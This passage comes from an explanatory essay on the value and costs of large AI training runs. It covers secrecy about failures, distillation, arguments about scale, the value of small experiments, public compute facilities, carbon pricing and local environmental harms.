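It is harder to work out how much of that value belongs to a particular run. GPT-6 came out of pretraining, reinforcement learning and the experiments that shaped them. The Yang–Mills proof also depended on earlier mathematics, on Lean and on the computing the model used to search for it. Several of these were probably indispensable, so if each gets credit for all the value that would have been lost without it, the credit adds up to far more than the total value.

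The value of a training run depends on what would have happened without it, and the same discovery might only have been delayed. If another company's model would have found the same proof six months later, the run brought the proof forward by six months. Douglas and colleagues have received several other submissions on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory, which suggests that others besides OpenAI were working on it, although the committee has not said whether any of them succeed. The value of an early hurricane forecast is easier to defend, because a forecast that arrives after the storm is useless.

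### What stays unpublished

Developers also learn from failures in large runs, and around 2022 some still published detailed accounts of them. Zhang, Roller and colleagues at Meta released the logbook of OPT's training along with the model. Hardware failures had forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues at Google, 2022) reports that the loss of the 540-billion-parameter model spiked about 20 times, which had not happened in the smaller versions. The team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data.

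The spikes came from a combination of particular data and a particular state of the weights, not from bad data alone. When the Google team trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, no spike appeared. Researchers learned this only because they trained at scale, but they could learn only so much from one run. They could not work out a principled way to prevent the spikes, because experimenting on the largest model would have cost too much.

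The largest companies now rarely publish such accounts. 凤凰网 reports that developers usually keep even the amount of training compute secret for competitive reasons, and that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged a drawback to revealing it. Pachocki accepted a similar drawback, that competitors would get a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. These disclosures are useful, but they consist of curves and limits and leave out the data, the settings and the ideas that failed.

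Outsiders who are given access to a company's research cannot always publish what they find. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, examined how far AI speeds up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust. Anthropic said the cuts were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable commercial motive, and some people worried about the pace of AI would welcome the cuts too.

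Negative results are probably the biggest loss. Most ideas that companies test before a final run presumably fail. A company that learns that a method stops working at 30 billion parameters has little reason to tell anyone, so its competitors may pay to run the same experiment. University researchers, who could seldom afford to run it themselves, never learn the result.

### How later developers catch up

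Secrecy slows the spread of knowledge but does not stop it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how developers with less compute learn from those with more by hiring their researchers, hearing rumours and reading what they do publish. Knowing that something works also helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had reasoning models of their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps a tenth as much as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

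A follower can also train its model on answers from the leader's model, which developers loosely call distillation. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several existing open models. The scores below are percentages on a mathematics competition (AIME) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |
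| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |

About 4 billion tokens of answers can be enough for this, less than a thousandth of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B. Companies have also done it to their rivals' models. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude.

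A developer that distills another developer's model gets a model that can solve the problems, but learns little about which data or rewards produced the skill. The table shows that small models lose much of the skill. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. It guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold, though the evidence is patchy.

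If followers could copy what works, they should need few experiments and spend most of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax does spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai spends about the same share as OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

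## Arguments over whether the cost is justified

Other developers get part of the value of a leading developer's training run without paying for it, and people who live near a data centre can bear part of the burden without ever using the model. A run can therefore be called worth it because the developer profited, because science learned enough from it, or because the public is better off. A run may meet one of these standards and fail another, as when a company profits from a run that teaches outsiders nothing.

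### The case for restraint

Schwartz and colleagues argued for Green AI for the sake of science as well as to reduce emissions. They wanted any undergraduate with a good idea and a laptop to have a chance of publishing at a leading conference. They also accepted that reuse by many projects can spread the cost of a large model.

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) write that AI research has acquired "an unhealthy taste for scale". They worry most about the questions that researchers drop because of it. They quote a reviewer who wondered whether the problem described in a paper would vanish with more data and a larger model, and who asked for a demonstration. Few university groups could afford one, but the reviewer's concern was reasonable, because results from small models sometimes reverse in larger ones.

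Varoquaux and colleagues also list applications that need little compute. Deep learning predicted the outcome of epilepsy surgery no better than logistic regression did. In tests from 2022, methods based on decision trees beat neural networks on the kind of tables that businesses keep, and ran much faster. These cases show that many useful problems don't need a large model, but not that large models are a bad way to do what they do best. Varoquaux and colleagues agree that scale is sometimes useful and argue for a better balance, though nobody has measured what the right balance would be.

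They count the advice to run experiments many times among the norms that raise research budgets beyond what universities can afford. They ask reviewers not to demand experiments more expensive than the ones already in the paper. This would help small groups, but it would also mean accepting more results from a single run, a problem for anyone who wants more reliable experiments.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) write in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that the risks and benefits of language technology "do not accrue to the same people". They ask whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody is building similar models for their language, Dhivehi. They ask the same about 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan.

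"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" got its main emissions figure wrong. It compared the 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide that an average person causes in a year with 284 tonnes for Google's architecture search, which actually emitted about 3.2 tonnes. But the largest training runs have since emitted far more than 284 tonnes, and the paper's argument about fairness doesn't depend on the exact total. A cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a run can be judged worthwhile even if the people it harms get nothing in return.

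### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, a program using massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods had already beaten programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

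Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computing. During a single research project, the available compute looks fixed, so building in human knowledge is the easiest way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, much more compute becomes available, and it mostly helps methods that can use it, which for Sutton are search and learning.

Varoquaux and colleagues reply that computing has become cheaper, but developers have also spent far more on it. They calculate that the size of large models doubled every five months, while the price of computer memory hardly changed in a decade. Sutton could still be right about which methods win, and Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute supports his view. But if a method wins only because developers spend many times more on it, falling prices do not cancel the added cost.

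The essay is also advice about which methods to study, so it doesn't show that any particular large run is worth its price today. If computing keeps getting cheaper, waiting becomes more attractive. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so a run that costs $50 million now would cost about $8 million next year. A developer who trains now pays about $42 million more to have the model a year earlier. That may be worthwhile for a company racing its competitors, but a scientist who wants to understand how networks learn can usually wait. The estimate is very uncertain, and not everyone can wait, because someone has to run the experiments that make next year's training cheaper.

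### One large run in place of many small ones

Another defence of large runs is that a single general model can spare thousands of people from training their own. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by more than 100 contributors led by Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford, includes a chapter on the environment by Peter Henderson, Lauren Gillespie and Dan Jurafsky. They point out that the developer can spread the initial cost of a large model over its lifetime. They also propose a balance sheet:

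value of a model = social benefit + environmental benefit − energy cost − social cost of carbon − other environmental harm

If the result is negative, they advise developers to consider a more efficient model, or not to deploy one at all.

Whether a general model saves energy depends on how many models it replaces and how much people use it. Suppose a general model takes 12.3 GWh to develop, as Olmo 3 did, and replaces 1,000 specialised models that would have taken 20 MWh each. That would save 7.7 GWh. But general models use more energy per query than specialised ones, according to research that Varoquaux and colleagues cite. If the difference is half a watt-hour, about 15 billion queries would cancel the saving. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, so at that scale the saving would be gone after about 15 queries per user.

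The number of replaced models and the extra energy per query are invented, and a model used mainly for research would look much better. The argument also assumes only one large run, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others each train their own general models and so repeat the same kind of run many times. If a model's weights stay private, it saves outsiders only the work they can do through the company's paid service.

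### Whether a run pays for its developer

Glenn Lockwood, who worked on training clusters at Microsoft, argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) that giant training runs are not worth their cost. Lockwood describes a massive computer that Microsoft built and OpenAI used to train a successor to GPT-4. Lockwood does not name the model, but the dates match GPT-4.5. OpenAI released it in February 2025, announced its retirement in April and withdrew it in July. At launch it cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, from which Lockwood infers that answering a query took about 120 GPUs instead of 8. Over the same period, OpenAI's first reasoning model was much more popular with users, though it had probably been trained on a smaller and older machine.

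This is an insider's account, but Lockwood calls it partly fact, partly extrapolation and partly editorial. The figure of 120 GPUs assumes that OpenAI had the same profit margin on both models. A short-lived product can also yield useful knowledge. OpenAI learned that reasoning training was a better use of money at that point, and its competitors learned the same thing without paying for the run. Because the evidence came from a single run, outsiders cannot tell how much of the disappointment was due to the model's size and how much to its data, settings or bad luck. Pretraining also kept improving, since OpenAI's published losses fell much faster after February 2026.

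Revenue growth gives investors a reason to keep paying for training. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that revenue at the fastest-growing AI company has risen about tenfold a year since 2023. But revenue doesn't show whether the company is profitable, and no one can say how much of it came from a particular training run.

### The value of a test

A developer can often calculate how much an experiment is worth before paying for it. Suppose a company planning a $50 million training programme is considering a new recipe that has a 40% chance of saving $5 million and a 60% chance of losing $2.5 million. Adopting the recipe without a test is worth $0.5 million on average (0.4 × $5 million − 0.6 × $2.5 million).

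Now suppose the company can first run an experiment that gives the right answer 80% of the time, about as often as small models correctly ranked pairs of data sets in *DataDecide*.

| Recipe | Test result | Probability | Decision | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Pass | 0.32 | Adopt | +$5 million |
| Good | Fail | 0.08 | Reject | 0 |
| Bad | Pass | 0.12 | Adopt | −$2.5 million |
| Bad | Fail | 0.48 | Reject | 0 |

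The average outcome is 0.32 × 5 − 0.12 × 2.5, or $1.3 million. The test therefore adds $0.8 million, and the company should not pay more than that for it. For a test that is right with probability a, the general formula is

value of the test = 3.5a − 2, in millions of dollars

A test that is right less than 57% of the time is worth nothing, because the company would do best to adopt the recipe whatever the result. Above that, each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth $35,000, which is the most the company should spend on additional seeds to gain it. A perfect test would be worth $1.5 million.

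By this reckoning, repeating Olmo 3 32B's pretraining once, at $2.1 million, would cost more than even perfect information is worth. A single run of each recipe at the size of Olmo 3 7B would cost about $0.94 million, which is also more than a test with 80% accuracy is worth. A company can therefore sensibly rely on small experiments that a scientist would find unconvincing. But if the programme cost $500 million and the gains and losses were also ten times larger, the same test would be worth $8 million, so the developers with the largest programmes have the most reason to test carefully.

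If the company publishes the result, other developers can benefit too. Suppose four others face the same choice and each also gains $0.8 million from the test. The test is then worth $4 million to the five together, but the company that pays for it counts only its own share. It would turn down a test costing $2 million, even though the group would be $2 million better off. The result may be less reliable for other developers' models, but even if it is right only 70% of the time for the other four, the test is still worth $2.6 million to the group.

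In this example, the test is useful only when the recipe fails, because the company would have adopted the recipe without the test. The recipe fails 56% of the time, and the company then avoids an average loss of $1.4 million. Publishing the failure would also strengthen the company's rivals, a disadvantage that the calculation leaves out.

### Telescopes and particle accelerators

Some researchers think governments should pay for AI the way they pay for expensive scientific instruments. Pierre Baldi, of the University of California, Irvine, calls for a public "AI telescope", a computing centre where academics could build and study the most powerful systems. He asks whether companies should be "the first and only ones" to look into superintelligence. The James Webb Space Telescope will cost about $10 billion over its lifetime, and the Large Hadron Collider a similar amount. Baldi expects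 the AI telescope to cost over $100 billion, and perhaps $1 trillion over one or two decades.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, nearly the lifetime cost of the Webb telescope. But physicists and astronomers share their instruments. Astronomers anywhere can apply for time on the Webb, reviewers judge the proposals without seeing the applicants' names, and the data usually become public within a year. The LHC's experiments have thousands of members and release data for outsiders to use, usually after about five years.

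Astronomers and particle physicists also help choose their next telescopes and accelerators through community-wide reviews, according to *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*. *Building big science from the bottom up* adds that a group that pays part of the cost of such a project gets a stake in it. Most frontier AI companies, by contrast, choose their training runs privately, keep the data and sell access to the finished model.

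Physicists also paid for a check on their results. The LHC has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, with separate designs and teams, and both found the Higgs boson in 2012. The closest equivalent in AI would be a second training run of the largest model by an independent team, which no frontier developer has published.

Defenders of the telescope comparison could reply that the cluster of chips is the telescope, since it trains one model after another, and each model is more like a single observation. That is fair, but it makes access more important, because outsiders get no time on the cluster. The comparison works much better for Apertus, a fully open model trained on a Swiss public supercomputer.

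A public facility would not necessarily solve the problem of single runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several possible versions of a "CERN for AI". One would provide computing for any large research project, another would train frontier models safely for the benefit of society, and others would focus on safety research or on public goods such as clean energy. If a centre spent its whole budget on one frontier model, countries would share the cost, but there would still be only one run.

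Access rules would matter as much as the budget. In *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), particle theorists propose pooling their resources as experimental physicists do, because single theory groups cannot afford frontier-scale computing. They also say that awarding computer time for promised results does not suit how they would use AI. A facility that funded only promising applications would similarly struggle to support repeated runs and negative results, since a group repeating an experiment can't promise a discovery.

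### Pricing the carbon

To include emissions in a cost-benefit analysis, economists use the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put it at $190 for emissions in 2020. The figure was $340 with more weight on harm to future generations and $120 with less. The federal government had used $51 in 2021. Since 2025, the Trump administration has told agencies to avoid such estimates unless the law requires them. The Stanford report of 2021 used $105, and the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated more than $1,000 in 2024.

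Olmo 3's final runs and development emitted 3,404 tonnes, and their 8.34 million GPU-hours would cost $16.7 million at $2 an hour.

| Social cost per tonne | Carbon cost of Olmo 3 | Share of the compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| $51 | $0.17 million | 1% |
| $105 | $0.36 million | 2% |
| $190 | $0.65 million | 4% |
| $340 | $1.16 million | 7% |
| $1,000 | $3.4 million | 20% |

The values are in dollars of different years. Adjusting for inflation since 2020 would raise the $190 to about $240, but this matters less than which row is used. The carbon would cost as much as the compute only if each tonne did about $4,900 of damage.

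The share also depends on the electricity supply and the price of a GPU-hour. At $1 an hour instead of $2, every percentage in the table doubles. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that Moshi, a speech model developed in France, used 3 million GPU-hours and emitted 319 tonnes. At $190 a tonne and $2 an hour, carbon adds only 1% to the compute cost. For GPT-4, the estimates in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* give 2.5%.

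A carbon tax of $190 a tonne would therefore stop few training runs, but it could move some to places with cleaner electricity. Training Olmo 3 in France would have cut its emissions by about 2,800 tonnes, assuming the 57 grams per kilowatt-hour that BLOOM's developers used for French electricity. The tax saving of about $540,000 would cover the move if computing in France cost up to 3% more.

### Harms that the carbon price leaves out

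Carbon emissions can be large even when the damage they cause is a small share of the compute bill. *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in November to buy 1.7 gigawatts of fossil-fuelled generators for $3.4 billion, and that they would emit about 6 million tonnes a year. At $190 a tonne, that is $1.1 billion of damage annually. At Olmo 3's power use per GPU, the generators could supply about 1.25 million GPUs, whose time would cost $22 billion a year at $2 an hour. The carbon damage is about 5% of that cost, but the emissions equal those of more than 1,700 projects like Olmo 3.

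Some critics prefer a carbon budget, a fixed limit on total emissions, to a carbon price. Under a price, a training run is justified if its benefit exceeds the damage from its emissions. Under a budget, every tonne emitted for training must be cut from some other use, however profitable the training is. Varoquaux and colleagues note that Microsoft and Google both said in 2024 that they would miss their climate targets because of AI's energy demands. Such limits are harder to keep because of the rebound effect, in which efficiency gains lead to more use.

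Critics and defenders also disagree about how much carbon AI emits. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 estimate that all data centres cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, with AI responsible for only part of that. Joshi, a critic of the industry, writes that AI may already emit more over its full life cycle than international aviation. Joshi's claim is broader because it includes more than the electricity that data centres use. Both agree that emissions are rising. Ostrovsky puts the non-renewable share of data centres' energy at about 65% in 2026, up from 60% in 2020, as companies have turned to gas.

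Training that emits less carbon can use more water. Moshi's developers estimated that the project consumed 19 million litres, more than the 15.9 million that Morrison and colleagues estimated for Olmo 3, although Moshi's emissions were less than a tenth as large. The two teams may have counted differently, but France's nuclear power stations evaporate a lot of water while emitting little carbon. A tax that moved training to France could therefore reduce emissions but increase water use. The importance of that increase depends on how scarce water is near the power station, which neither total reflects.

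Air pollution is even more local. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power the data centre where it trained Grok 4. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers, which found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods afterwards. The harm depends on how many people live downwind and whether the turbines have pollution controls, so a price per tonne of carbon doesn't capture it.

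The effect on electricity bills is harder to establish. States with many data centres often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025, possibly because utilities could spread grid costs over more sales. But in early 2026, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some analysts instead blame poor demand forecasts.

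Bender and colleagues' objection applies in Memphis as much as in the Maldives. People near the turbines can use Grok on the same terms as everyone else, but they also breathe the exhaust. Neither a carbon tax nor a net benefit to the public from the training run would compensate them. Filters or a grid connection would reduce the harm directly, and the developer could pay for either without giving up the run.
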